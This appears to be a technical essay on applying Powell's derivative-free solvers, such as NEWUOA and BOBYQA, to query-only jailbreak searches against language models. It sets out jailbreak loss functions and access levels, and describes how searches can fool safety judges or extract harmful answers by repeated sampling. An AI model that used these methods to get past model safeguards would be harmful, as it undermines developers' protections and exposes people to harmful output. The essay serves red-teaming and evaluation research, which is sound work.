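# Model-based derivative-free optimisation as a way to search for jailbreaks through queries alone

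## What a jailbreak search minimises and what an outsider can measure

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developers trained or configured it to refuse. People find many jailbreaks by hand, but a program can also search for them by trying inputs and keeping those that bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. This is an optimisation problem in which the program tries to minimise the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from complying. With a copy of the model's weights, the program can calculate which changes to the input will lower the loss. An outsider who uses the model through an API, the interface through which customers send inputs and receive answers, doesn't have the weights and must work from the answers alone.

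Derivative-free optimisation is the branch of numerical mathematics that deals with minimising a function using only its values. Its model-based methods, such as Michael Powell's solver NEWUOA, fit an easily computed function to the values already seen and use it to choose the next point to try. Powell built his solvers for smooth functions of real variables. In a jailbreak search, the input is text, and the signal is often much cruder than a smooth function would give.

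### From tokens to refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025). The model replaces each input token with an embedding, a vector of real numbers learnt in training. The network's layers transform these vectors, and the last layer produces one vector, h, that represents the text so far.

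Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, wrote out the final step. The model multiplies h by a matrix with one row per token, which gives every token i in the vocabulary a score zᵢ, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At any temperature above zero, the same input can produce different answers.

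A model that has had only this kind of training continues harmful text as readily as any other. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes two later stages that developers use to curb unwanted outputs. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it to produce answers that a second model scores highly, after training that second model on people's comparisons between answers. Both stages make the tokens of a refusal likely after a harmful request and those of a compliant answer unlikely.

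Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so even an unlikely harmful answer remains possible. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. None succeeded with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, a language model acting as judge counted 25 of the requests as successes. That count is probably too high, because some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and choosing among 100 answers gives an automated judge many chances to err. Still, the result fits the view that safety training suppresses harmful answers without removing them.

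Operators often add filters, which are separate classifiers that check the request, the answer or both, and block what they flag. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) names Llama Guard and WildGuard as widely used examples. To an outsider, the model and its filters form one target, and a blocked answer can look much like a refusal.

NIST defines a jailbreak by intent, as a user's attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. Defining it by result is more convenient for a search. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a transformation that maps a harmful base request to a new input, and a judge decides whether the model's answer counts as a success. Such transformations include translating the request and adding a suffix, which is a run of extra tokens after the request. Adding a suffix is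 the easiest to write as mathematics.

### The search as a minimisation problem

Let q be the request, V the vocabulary and s a suffix of L tokens. The search keeps q fixed and looks for

s* = argmin loss(s), over all s in Vᴸ

which is how Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, state it. The space has |V|ᴸ members. Google's Gemma 4 E4B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which is 2¹⁸, so there are 2³⁶⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸. Nobody can enumerate that. Even the immediate surroundings of a single suffix are large: changing one token out of the 20 gives about 5.2 million neighbours, each of which would cost a query.

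The choice of loss matters as much as the size of the space. Searchers use three.

The target-phrase loss starts from an opening phrase with which a compliant answer would plausibly begin. Call its tokens y₁ to yₘ. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model opens with exactly this phrase. Since the model produces one token at a time, the probability of the phrase is a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

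loss(s) = −[log p(y₁ | q, s) + log p(y₂ | q, s, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | q, s, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)]

Suppose a phrase has two tokens with probabilities 0.001 and 0.5, which gives a loss of 7.6 in natural logarithms. A different suffix doubles the first probability to 0.002, and the loss drops to 6.9. The model would still open with something else 999 times in 1,000, so the answers would look no different, but the lower loss shows that the new suffix is an improvement.

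A low loss doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because a model can open agreeably and then decline. Najmuldeen and Mousavi's experiments give some idea of how well the loss tracks success. They attacked versions of Llama 3-8B that stop computing after 15, 18, 21 or all 32 layers, using 50 requests from each of two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The loss that the attack reached fell steadily with depth. In the same order, the success rates were 4%, 12%, 12% and 28% on HarmBench, and 2%, 0%, 12% and 28% on AdvBench. Success generally rose as the loss fell, though not at every step. With 50 requests, the drop from 2% to 0% is a difference of one request, so it is weak evidence that the two diverge.

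The judge loss scores the answer itself. A judge is a program, usually a language model, that rates how harmful an answer is. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula of one well-known scheme, StrongREJECT, in which the judge decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0) and rates its specificity a and convincingness c from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − r)(a + c − 2) / 8

A search can minimise one minus this score. This objective has only nine possible values, and every refusal gets the highest, however close the model came to complying. Some judges give finer scores. Gao took the probabilities that a judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether an answer is harmful, and divided the first by their sum. A searcher who runs the judge on their own computer can do this even when the target returns only text. This ratio varies smoothly with the judge's logits, but it can change only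 when the target's text changes.

The refusal loss is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. It is constant on each side of the boundary between refusal and compliance, so a refusal doesn't show how far the prompt is from that boundary.

### Judges and the attack success rate

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge labels harmful. Usually one such answer among up to K is enough. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if each answer has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 answers succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its K. On the model Vicuna, they found that an attack that rewrites the request led an attack built on nested fiction by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack trailed by 50 points after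 they changed the number of answers allowed to each attack and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one.

The choice of judge can matter even more. The crudest judges look for standard refusal phrases and count every other answer as a success. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% by that rule, but 2.7% when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. They examined 50 answers from Vicuna, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

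Better judges also make errors. Gao compared four of them with the majority verdict of human annotators on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general models with a grading prompt caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, and 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. These three models were small and open, and Gao did not tune the prompt, so the low catch rates may not apply to stronger judges.

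*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026), however, found that judges, including the same trained classifier, did little better than chance when compared with 6,642 human labels on answers from models under attack. The two findings can be reconciled because the study labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right and left the hard cases.

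However, a search collects hard cases, because a program that minimises a judge's score will accept a suffix that the judge scores wrongly as readily as one that breaks the model. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, an attack that samples many randomly altered requests had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. Gao showed the opposite error by running a gradient-based search against the trained classifier itself. In 21 of 30 cases, an added suffix made the classifier pass an answer it had confidently labelled harmful. It seems prudent to distrust any success rate for which the search and the final count used the same judge, unless people have checked a sample.

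A comparison between solvers must therefore meet the two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate the same quantity, which means the solvers must be given the same requests and the same number of attempts, and the judge must measure that quantity accurately.

### What each level of access reveals

Papers use different names for the same level of access. When a model returns its output scores, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a black box, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls this grey-box access. For a solver, the important difference between levels of access is which losses it can compute.

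| Access | What a query returns | Target-phrase loss | Judge loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Text, all probabilities, gradients | Value and slope | Value | Value |
| Score | Text and log-probabilities | Value, for tokens the API reports | Value | Value |
| Text-only | Text | Rough estimate by repeated sampling | Value | Value |
| Yes or no | One bit | None | None | Value |

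White-box access means having the model's weights. With them, the searcher can calculate the gradient of the target-phrase loss, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each coordinate of each embedding. The greedy coordinate gradient attack uses this gradient to pick promising token replacements.

With score access, a searcher can see the value of the loss but not its gradient. They can tell that the loss fell from 7.6 to 6.9, provided the API reports a log-probability for each token of the chosen phrase. An API that lists only the few most likely tokens may omit one the searcher needs, particularly early in a search, when a compliant opening is still unlikely.

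With text-only access, the searcher could in principle estimate the probability of the phrase by sending the same input many times and counting how often the phrase appears. A phrase with probability 0.001 appears about once in 1,000 queries, so the estimate is useless when the phrase is unlikely, which is when the search most needs it. In practice, the searcher can use only the judge loss and the refusal loss. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the text-only setting as the hardest and as increasingly common.

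The last row covers products that show a user only whether a request went through. Here the refusal loss is all there is.

Developers and evaluators have good reason to run such searches on their own systems, because red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) shows where safety training fails and whether a repair has worked. A fixed list of known jailbreaks is a poor test, because a defence can block every item on the list and little else. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A developer can use the model's weights in such tests, but an outside evaluator often has only the API, and a developer who wants to know what a customer could do must also test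 through the API alone.

Nasr and colleagues also report that small changes of wording can shift a model's behaviour by large and unpredictable amounts, so they generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. This is awkward for a solver like Powell's, which proposes points in a space of real numbers and relies on nearby points having similar values. Token embeddings provide a space of real numbers. In Gemma 4 E4B, each token's embedding has 2,560 numbers, so 20 tokens give 51,200 coordinates. But an API accepts only tokens, so the searcher must first replace each proposed vector with the nearest embedding of a real token, a step called projection. The searcher may then get back a log-probability, one of nine scores or a single bit. Can a solver built for smooth functions find jailbreaks under these conditions, and can it do so in fewer queries than a simpler search?

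## How Powell's solvers work

Michael Powell, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, designed his solvers for functions whose values take a lot of time or work to obtain and whose derivatives nobody can compute. The values might come from physical experiments or long simulations, and *Parallel Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization via Rank-Two KKT Updates* (2026) mentions problems in which one evaluation can take hours. When evaluations take that long, it is worth doing a lot of arithmetic between them to save even a few. Powell's solvers do this arithmetic on the fitted function, called the surrogate, which is usually a quadratic that a computer can minimise in very little time.

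*BUP-TR* (2026) describes the loop that model-based solvers share. The solver approximately minimises its surrogate inside a trust region, a ball around the best point so far. It then evaluates the real function at the resulting point and accepts or rejects that point by comparing the actual reduction with the predicted one. Trust-region methods remain the most widely adopted model-based methods, according to *Enhancing Model Based Derivative Free Optimization using Direct Search* (2026). NEWUOA, which Powell (2006) described in *The NEWUOA software for unconstrained optimization without derivatives*, follows the same loop and differs from earlier solvers mainly in how few function values it needs to maintain a quadratic model.

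### A quadratic with more coefficients than data

Let f be the function to minimise, x a vector of n real numbers and xₖ the best point after k iterations. The surrogate gives a value for every step d away from xₖ:

Q(xₖ + d) = c + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

Here c is a number, g is a vector of n slopes, and H is the Hessian, an n × n matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slopes change. H is symmetric, so it has n(n+1)/2 independent entries. The number of coefficients is therefore

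1 + n + n(n+1)/2 = (n+1)(n+2)/2

Each evaluation of f gives one equation, Q(yⱼ) = f(yⱼ), and the points yⱼ used in these equations form the interpolation set. To determine every coefficient of Q, the solver needs as many points as there are coefficients: 6 for two variables, 66 for ten and 5,151 for a hundred. A 20-token suffix in Gemma 4 E4B has 51,200 coordinates, which would require about 1.3 billion points.

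A linear model, which leaves out H, needs only n + 1 points, as Chen, Hare and Wiebe (2023) note in *Q-fully quadratic modeling and its application in a random subspace derivative-free method*. But unless it is flat, a linear function keeps falling in one direction, so its minimum over a ball always lies on the edge. The model therefore can't locate a minimum of the objective inside the ball.

NEWUOA takes a middle course. The user chooses the number of points, m, anywhere between n + 2 and the full (n+1)(n+2)/2, and the usual choice is 2n + 1. With a hundred variables, that means 201 points instead of 5,151. The first 2n + 1 points are the starting point x₀ and one step of length Δ in each direction along each coordinate axis. If eᵢ is the unit vector along axis i, the three values on that axis give

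slope = [f(x₀ + Δeᵢ) − f(x₀ − Δeᵢ)] / 2Δ

curvature = [f(x₀ + Δeᵢ) − 2f(x₀) + f(x₀ − Δeᵢ)] / Δ²

These formulas determine c, g and the diagonal of H. They do not determine the remaining n(n−1)/2 coefficients, one for each pair of variables, which describe how a change in one variable alters the slope along the other. NEWUOA initially sets them all to zero.

### Choosing the model that changes least

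After a normal iteration, the solver has one new value. It adds the new point to the interpolation set and drops an old one, so the model must now match a slightly different set of m values. Infinitely many quadratics do so when m is below the full count. NEWUOA picks the one whose Hessian is closest to the old Hessian, which means that it minimises

‖H_new − H_old‖² = the sum of the squared changes in all n² entries

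subject to the m equations. The square root of this sum is the Frobenius norm of the change. Powell worked out the method in a 2004 paper on least Frobenius norm updating. In *Beyond symmetric Broyden for updating quadratic models in minimization without derivatives* (2010), he called it the symmetric Broyden method and wrote that it usually works well in practice.

The calculation is simpler than it looks, because the old model already matches f at the m − 1 points that stay. The correction D = Q_new − Q_old must be zero at those points, and at the new point it must equal the old model's error:

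D(xₖ + d) = f(xₖ + d) − Q_old(xₖ + d)

If the old model predicted the new value exactly, D is zero everywhere and the model stays as it was. Otherwise, D is the prediction error multiplied by a function that depends only on where the points lie. To find it, the solver uses Lagrange multipliers, which turn the minimisation into m + n + 1 linear equations. In the solution, the change in H is a weighted sum with one term per interpolation point:

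H_new − H_old = Σⱼ λⱼ (yⱼ − x₀)(yⱼ − x₀)ᵀ

The weights λⱼ satisfy Σⱼ λⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ λⱼ(yⱼ − x₀) = 0. The solver stores the inverse of this linear system's matrix and updates it at every iteration, so it never has to solve the system from scratch.

That saving in arithmetic was the original motive for using fewer points. In *The BOBYQA algorithm for bound constrained optimization without derivatives*, Powell (2009) explained that the number of operations per update is proportional to n² with 2n + 1 points, and to n⁴ with enough points to determine the whole quadratic. Using fewer points also greatly reduced the number of function evaluations, which he hadn't expected. In his tests with up to 320 variables, the number of evaluations often grew only in proportion to n, although the full quadratic has about n²/2 coefficients.

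With so few values, the solver can't have found the true Hessian. Powell confirmed this in a range of experiments with quadratic f. The error in the final H was more than half the size of the true Hessian, yet the distance to the minimum had fallen by a factor of at least a million. Evidently, a solver can take good steps with a poor H, provided the model is accurate in the directions the solver is about to use.

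When f is quadratic, NEWUOA's updates never move H farther from the true Hessian. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the true Hessian is among the candidates that fit the data and NEWUOA moves H to the nearest candidate. For other functions, the argument holds only approximately, over regions where the curvature of f changes little.

The choice of 2n + 1 is a rule of thumb. *Developments of NEWUOA for unconstrained minimization without derivatives* (2007) reports a case with 160 variables in which using 166 points instead of 321 reduced the number of iterations, which surprised Powell.

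### One iteration of NEWUOA

An ordinary iteration starts with a best point xₖ, an interpolation set, a model Q and a trust-region radius Δ. It has five steps.

1. The solver looks for the step d that minimises Q(xₖ + d) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ Δ. This is the trust-region subproblem, and it costs no evaluations of f. Powell's code solves it approximately. It starts at the centre of the ball, moves along a sequence of descent directions, and, if it reaches the edge, searches along the edge for further reductions.

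2. It evaluates f at xₖ + d, which in a jailbreak search would cost at least one query.

3. It computes the ratio of the actual decrease to the predicted decrease:

   r = [f(xₖ) − f(xₖ + d)] / [Q(xₖ) − Q(xₖ + d)]

4. It changes the radius. If r is at most 0.1, the new Δ is half the length of d. If r is above 0.7, the new Δ is twice the length of d or half the old Δ, whichever is larger. For values of r in between, it is the length of d or half the old Δ, again whichever is larger.

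5. It puts the new point into the interpolation set, removes an old one and updates Q. It prefers to remove a point far from the best one, but it also checks that the remaining points still determine the model well.

NEWUOA moves the best point to xₖ + d whenever f is lower there, however small the decrease. It uses the ratio only to manage the radius and decide what to do next. Many other trust-region methods are stricter. The one in *Computation of sparse low degree interpolating polynomials* (2013), for example, rejects a step if the ratio falls below a set threshold.

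A failed step also yields a value, which normally goes into the model. The method therefore needs few evaluations, because a point that is useless as a solution can still correct the next prediction.

### Two iterations by hand

With two variables, u and v, a quadratic has six coefficients and NEWUOA uses five points, so one coefficient is open. Take the smooth function

f(u, v) = u² + v² + ½u²v² − 4.8u − 5.6v

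and start at (0, 0) with Δ = 1. The first five points are the origin and one step each way along the two axes. The term ½u²v² is zero on both axes, so the five values contain no trace of it, and the first model is

Q₁(u, v) = u² + v² − 4.8u − 5.6v

The lowest of the five values is −4.60, at (0, 1). The contours of Q₁ are circles around its minimum at (2.4, 2.8), which is 3 units from (0, 1). The lowest point of Q₁ within 1 unit of (0, 1) is therefore a third of the way to that minimum. This gives d = (0.8, 0.6) and a trial point at (0.8, 1.6).

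Q₁ predicts −9.60 at the trial point, a decrease of 5.00. The real value is −8.78, a decrease of 4.18, so r = 4.18/5.00 = 0.84. The best point moves to (0.8, 1.6), and Δ doubles to 2 because r is above 0.7.

Now the solver updates the model. The point (0, −1) is farthest from the new best point and leaves the set. Three of the four points that stay lie on the u axis, so the slope and curvature along u can't change. Two entries of H remain adjustable: the curvature along v, which changes by some amount b, and the cross term, which changes by some amount c. To keep the match at (0, 1), the slope along v at the origin must change by −b/2. The correction must also make up the error of 0.82 at the new point, which gives the condition

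0.48b + 1.28c = 0.82

The cross term appears twice in H, so the squared size of the change is b² + 2c². A correction to the cross term alone would have a squared size of 0.82, and a correction to the curvature alone 2.91. The smallest possible value is 0.64, at b = 0.37 and c = 0.50. The second model is

Q₂(u, v) = u² + 1.19v² + 0.50uv − 4.8u − 5.79v

For the second iteration, the solver sets both slopes of Q₂ to zero:

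2u + 0.50v = 4.8

0.50u + 2.37v = 5.79

The solution is (1.89, 2.04). It is 1.18 units from the best point, inside the radius of 2, so it becomes the next trial point. Q₂ predicts −10.44 there, a decrease of 1.66. The real value is −5.33, an increase of 3.45, so r is about −2.1. The best point stays at (0.8, 1.6).

| Evaluation | Point (u, v) | Predicted value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | none | 0.00 |
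| 2 | (1, 0) | none | −3.80 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | none | −4.60 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | none | 5.80 |
| 5 | (0, −1) | none | 6.60 |
| 6 | (0.80, 1.60) | −9.60 | −8.78 |
| 7 | (1.89, 2.04) | −10.44 | −5.33 |

The second step failed because Q₂ had the wrong curvature along u. The curvature of f in that direction is 2 + v², which is 4.56 at the best point, but Q₂ still had the value 2 from the first points, where v was zero. It therefore underestimated how steeply f climbs as u increases, and the step went too far. The next model must match −5.33 at the failed point, which will correct much of this error. The search is already fairly close to the true minimum, which is about −9.17 at (0.66, 2.30).

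The rule for a poor ratio gives a new radius of half of 1.18, or 0.59, but NEWUOA would set it to 1 because it also keeps a second radius.

### The second radius and repairs to the interpolation set

The second radius, ρ, is a lower limit on Δ. Both start at the same value, which is 1 in the example. Δ may rise and fall between iterations, but ρ never increases, and the solver reduces it only when progress at the current scale seems to have stopped. Whenever the rule for Δ gives a value of 1.5ρ or less, NEWUOA sets Δ equal to ρ.

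Powell explained that the lower limit keeps the interpolation points well apart until late in the calculation. The solver estimates slopes and curvatures by dividing differences between function values by distances between points. If the points are very close together, the division magnifies any error in the values, and in Powell's setting even rounding errors can distort the model. For the same reason, NEWUOA doesn't evaluate the function after a step shorter than ρ/2. It treats such a step as a sign that the model can bring little further improvement at this scale.

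A short step or a poor ratio can occur because the region is too large for any quadratic to fit f, in which case a smaller region helps. It can also occur because the interpolation points are badly placed, and then the model stays bad however small the region is.

A three-point example shows how badly placed points spoil a model. Let f(u, v) = u², which doesn't depend on v, and fit a linear model to its values at (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.001). The values are 0, 0.01 and 0.01. The first two points give a slope of 0.1 along u. To match the third value, the slope along v must satisfy

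−0.1 × 0.1 + 0.001 × slope = 0.01

so the slope is 20, when the true slope is zero. A step of 0.1 in the direction of falling v should, by this model, reduce f by 2, but in reality f doesn't change at all. The three points lie almost on a line, and the model has to infer the slope along v from a displacement of 0.001. If the third point is (0, 0.1) instead, the slope along v comes out as exactly zero.

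NEWUOA therefore checks the positions of its points before it reduces ρ. If a point lies more than 2Δ from the best one, the solver uses an evaluation to replace it. To choose the new position, it uses the point's Lagrange function, which equals 1 at that point and 0 at all the others in the set. The solver looks near the best point for a place where this function is large in absolute value, because an evaluation there supplies information that the other points don't. It evaluates f there whether or not the model predicts a decrease. Powell calls the corresponding iterations in BOBYQA, the successor to NEWUOA, "alternative" iterations. According to the Numerical Algorithms Group, Py-BOBYQA, a Python version of BOBYQA, also checks regularly that the points are well spaced and moves them if they aren't.

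If no point is too far away and the latest steps have still been short or poor, NEWUOA reduces ρ, usually by a factor of ten, and continues at the finer scale. The user sets the initial and final values of ρ, and NEWUOA stops when it has finished its work at the final value. A separate setting caps the number of evaluations.

### What theory guarantees

In ordinary calculus-based optimisation, the model is a Taylor expansion, which automatically becomes more accurate as the region shrinks. An interpolation model has no such property, as the three-point example shows. *Derivative-Free Bound-Constrained Optimization for Solving Structured Problems with Surrogate Models* (2022) explains that the theory must therefore supply bounds on the model's errors in value and gradient. A model is fully linear on the ball of radius Δ around x if, for every step s with ‖s‖ ≤ Δ,

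|f(x + s) − Q(x + s)| ≤ κ₁Δ²

‖∇f(x + s) − ∇Q(x + s)‖ ≤ κ₂Δ

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ must not depend on x or Δ. Halving Δ therefore halves the bound on the gradient error and cuts the bound on the value error to a quarter.

The one-variable case shows where these orders come from. Suppose f has a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. The straight line through the values at x and x + Δ has a slope equal to the average slope of f between the two points, so it differs from the slope of f at x by at most LΔ/2. Elsewhere in the region, the slope of f differs from its slope at x by at most LΔ, so the gradient error is at most 3LΔ/2 throughout the region.

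The error in the line's value at x + s has two sources. The function can bend away from its tangent by at most Ls²/2, and the error in the line's slope adds at most LΔ|s|/2. Since |s| is at most Δ, the total error is at most LΔ².

With more variables, the positions of the points enter the constants. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods for Convex-Constrained Optimization* (2021) gives a bound for a linear model with n + 1 points. Let y₀ be the centre of the region, with Δ no larger than 1 and all points within βΔ of y₀. Then for any y in the region,

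|(y − y₀)ᵀ(g − ∇f(y₀))| ≤ nΛLβ²Δ²/2

The left side is the error that a wrong gradient causes in the predicted change of f. Λ, which measures how well the points are placed, is an upper limit on the absolute values of their linear Lagrange functions in the region. In the three-point example, Λ is about 200 when the points are nearly in line and about 2.4 after the third point moves to (0, 0.1). The bound also contains n, the number of variables, so the guarantee weakens as n grows, even when the points are well placed.

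These bounds explain why a trust-region method doesn't get stuck on a slope. Suppose the gradient of f at the best point has length G > 0. A good step of length Δ should reduce f by roughly GΔ, while the model's error is of order Δ². As Δ shrinks, the error becomes small compared with the predicted decrease, so the ratio r approaches 1 and the step succeeds. The model's gradient doesn't have to be precise for this, a point that *Enhancing Model Based Derivative Free Optimization using Direct Search* stresses, provided the model's error shrinks with the region.

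Conn, Scheinberg and Vicente used this reasoning to prove, as *Computation of sparse low degree interpolating polynomials* reports, that a method with fully linear models converges to a point where the gradient is zero. With fully quadratic models, which satisfy tighter bounds, the limit also meets the second-order condition for a minimum. This is called global convergence because it holds from any starting point, but the limit may still be a local minimum, with much lower values elsewhere.

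The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- f has a gradient everywhere in the area that the search visits, and the gradient is Lipschitz.
- The solver can evaluate f at any vector of real numbers that it proposes.
- The values are exact, so that a second evaluation at the same point would give the same result.
- The interpolation points stay within a fixed multiple of Δ of the best point, and Λ stays below a fixed limit.
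- The entries of the model's H stay bounded.
- f has a lower bound, so that the search can't descend for ever.

The solver can enforce the fourth assumption by repairing its interpolation set, and it can monitor the fifth. Whether the other four hold depends on the problem.

Even when all six hold, the proof doesn't transfer directly to Powell's software. Conn, Scheinberg and Vicente analysed a method that uses special iterations to improve the model. Its convergence guarantee requires that it can restore the bounds in arbitrarily small regions. Powell wrote that his knowledge of convergence theory "had nothing to do with" the success of the least-change update, and that the theory didn't address algorithms that reach high accuracy with far fewer than n² evaluations. The reasons to trust NEWUOA on a new problem are therefore mostly empirical, and they are strongest for problems like those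 people have tested it on.

### The rest of the family

Powell wrote five solvers of this general type, which differ in the constraints they accept and in how much of the model they determine from data.

| Solver | Constraints on the variables | Surrogate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBYLA | General inequalities | Linear | n + 1 |
| UOBYQA | None | Fully determined quadratic | (n+1)(n+2)/2 |
| NEWUOA | None | Least-change quadratic | Usually 2n + 1 |
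| BOBYQA | A lower and an upper bound on each variable | Least-change quadratic | Usually 2n + 1 |
| LINCOA | Linear inequalities | Least-change quadratic | Usually 2n + 1 |

NEWUOA's least-change update replaced the complete quadratic fit used by its predecessor, UOBYQA. With a hundred variables, UOBYQA needs 5,151 evaluations to build its first complete model. This matters less on small problems, and the complete quadratic includes every cross term from the start.

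BOBYQA, which researchers have since used to attack image classifiers, reuses most of NEWUOA's methods but adds bounds on the variables. These bounds change the trust-region subproblem. When a variable reaches a bound and minimising the model would move it past that bound, the solver holds the variable fixed and continues with the others. Each variable's lower and upper bounds must be at least twice the initial trust-region radius apart, so that the first interpolation points fit between them. Rounding errors occasionally corrupt the stored inverse matrix that the solver uses to update its model, so Powell added a procedure called RESCUE, which restores the matrix and moves a few interpolation points if necessary.

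Powell wrote all five solvers in an old dialect of Fortran. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) describes PDFO, a package that lets Python and MATLAB users call the original code. PRIMA, a later project by Zaikun Zhang, rewrites the solvers in modern Fortran and corrects faults in the originals. Results for "NEWUOA" or "BOBYQA" can therefore come from different implementations of the same method.

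### Comparisons with finite differences

An alternative to building a surrogate is to estimate the gradient directly. In a forward difference, a solver moves one variable by a small amount h, measures the change in f and divides it by h. Doing this for all n variables gives an approximate gradient, which the solver can pass to any standard gradient method. Each gradient takes n + 1 evaluations. Central differences, which move each variable both ways, are more accurate but take 2n evaluations.

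For a long time, specialists in derivative-free optimisation paid little attention to this approach. In *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021), Shi, Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers dismissed it as too fragile or as needing too many function evaluations, without testing it. They count only two short paragraphs on its practical potential in the comprehensive survey by Larson, Menickelly and Wild, *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019). Meanwhile, practitioners used it all the time, often without knowing, because much standard software uses finite differences when the user supplies no derivatives. The BFGS solver in SciPy, a widely used Python library, does this.

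Shi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark by Moré and Wild in which model-based trust-region solvers like Powell's clearly beat the Nelder–Mead simplex method and a leading pattern search. Both of these are direct searches, which compare values at sampled points without fitting a model. Rios and Sahinidis later confirmed that direct searches were inefficient. On ordinary test functions, then, fitting a model takes fewer evaluations than only comparing points.

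Shi and colleagues tested whether NEWUOA also saves evaluations compared with finite differences. They ran it against L-BFGS, a gradient method that estimates curvature from its recent steps, using finite-difference gradients. The test used 73 smooth problems with up to 300 variables from CUTEst, a standard collection. Each solver ran until it came within about one part in a million of the best known value or had used 500 evaluations per variable. The comparison left out thirteen problems on which the solvers reached different minima, two on which one solver failed, and six that NEWUOA happened to solve with its initial sample.

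On most of the remaining problems, L-BFGS with forward differences needed fewer evaluations than NEWUOA. This surprised the researchers, because Powell had designed NEWUOA to use few evaluations, while L-BFGS uses about n to estimate each gradient. Central differences needed many more evaluations than forward differences and rarely gave a better final answer. When the functions had no noise, finite-difference methods were also at least as efficient as COBYLA on problems with inequality constraints, and at least as efficient as a specialised model-based solver on least-squares problems.

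NEWUOA's own arithmetic also took much longer as the problems grew. On one representative problem with 100 variables, NEWUOA used 0.89 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.07 seconds for L-BFGS with forward differences. With 500 variables, the times were 242 seconds and 0.47 seconds. These functions take almost no time to evaluate, but when each evaluation takes seconds, the arithmetic is a much smaller share of the total time.

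Finite differences also have an advantage in waiting time, because all the evaluations for one gradient can run at once, whereas NEWUOA needs each result before it can choose the next point. In 2021, Shi and colleagues knew of no model-based trust-region software that gained much from parallel evaluation. *Parallel Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization via Rank-Two KKT Updates* is a recent attempt to fill that gap.

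This is one study, with one main competitor for each type of problem and every solver on its default settings, and its authors asked others to check the results. It still removes the simplest argument for NEWUOA, that a fitted model must need fewer function evaluations than a gradient estimated from differences. When Shi and colleagues added artificial noise to the function values, NEWUOA moved ahead, but not by much.

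Both approaches need more evaluations as the number of variables grows. Chen and colleagues describe most current model-based methods as inefficient in high dimensions. Some newer versions reduce the work by building each model in a small, randomly chosen subspace. For a search over all 51,200 coordinates of a 20-token suffix, one forward-difference gradient would take 51,201 evaluations, and NEWUOA, at its default setting, would need 102,401 before its first step.

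## The case for fitting a model to the queries

NEWUOA needs too many queries to build its first model if it is run unmodified over every coordinate of a 20-token suffix. An attack can still use the idea behind the solver, which is to choose each new point using every value already obtained. Researchers who fit surrogates in attacks first shrink the search space, and then argue that each query should inform all the later ones.

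### What a rejected candidate can still show

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* that API queries usually cost money, and that earlier red-teaming methods sent their test inputs without learning from past results. Fitting a surrogate model to those results needn't slow a search much. In one of their experiments, a run of 20,000 queries with a surrogate took three hours on one graphics processor, or about half a second per query.

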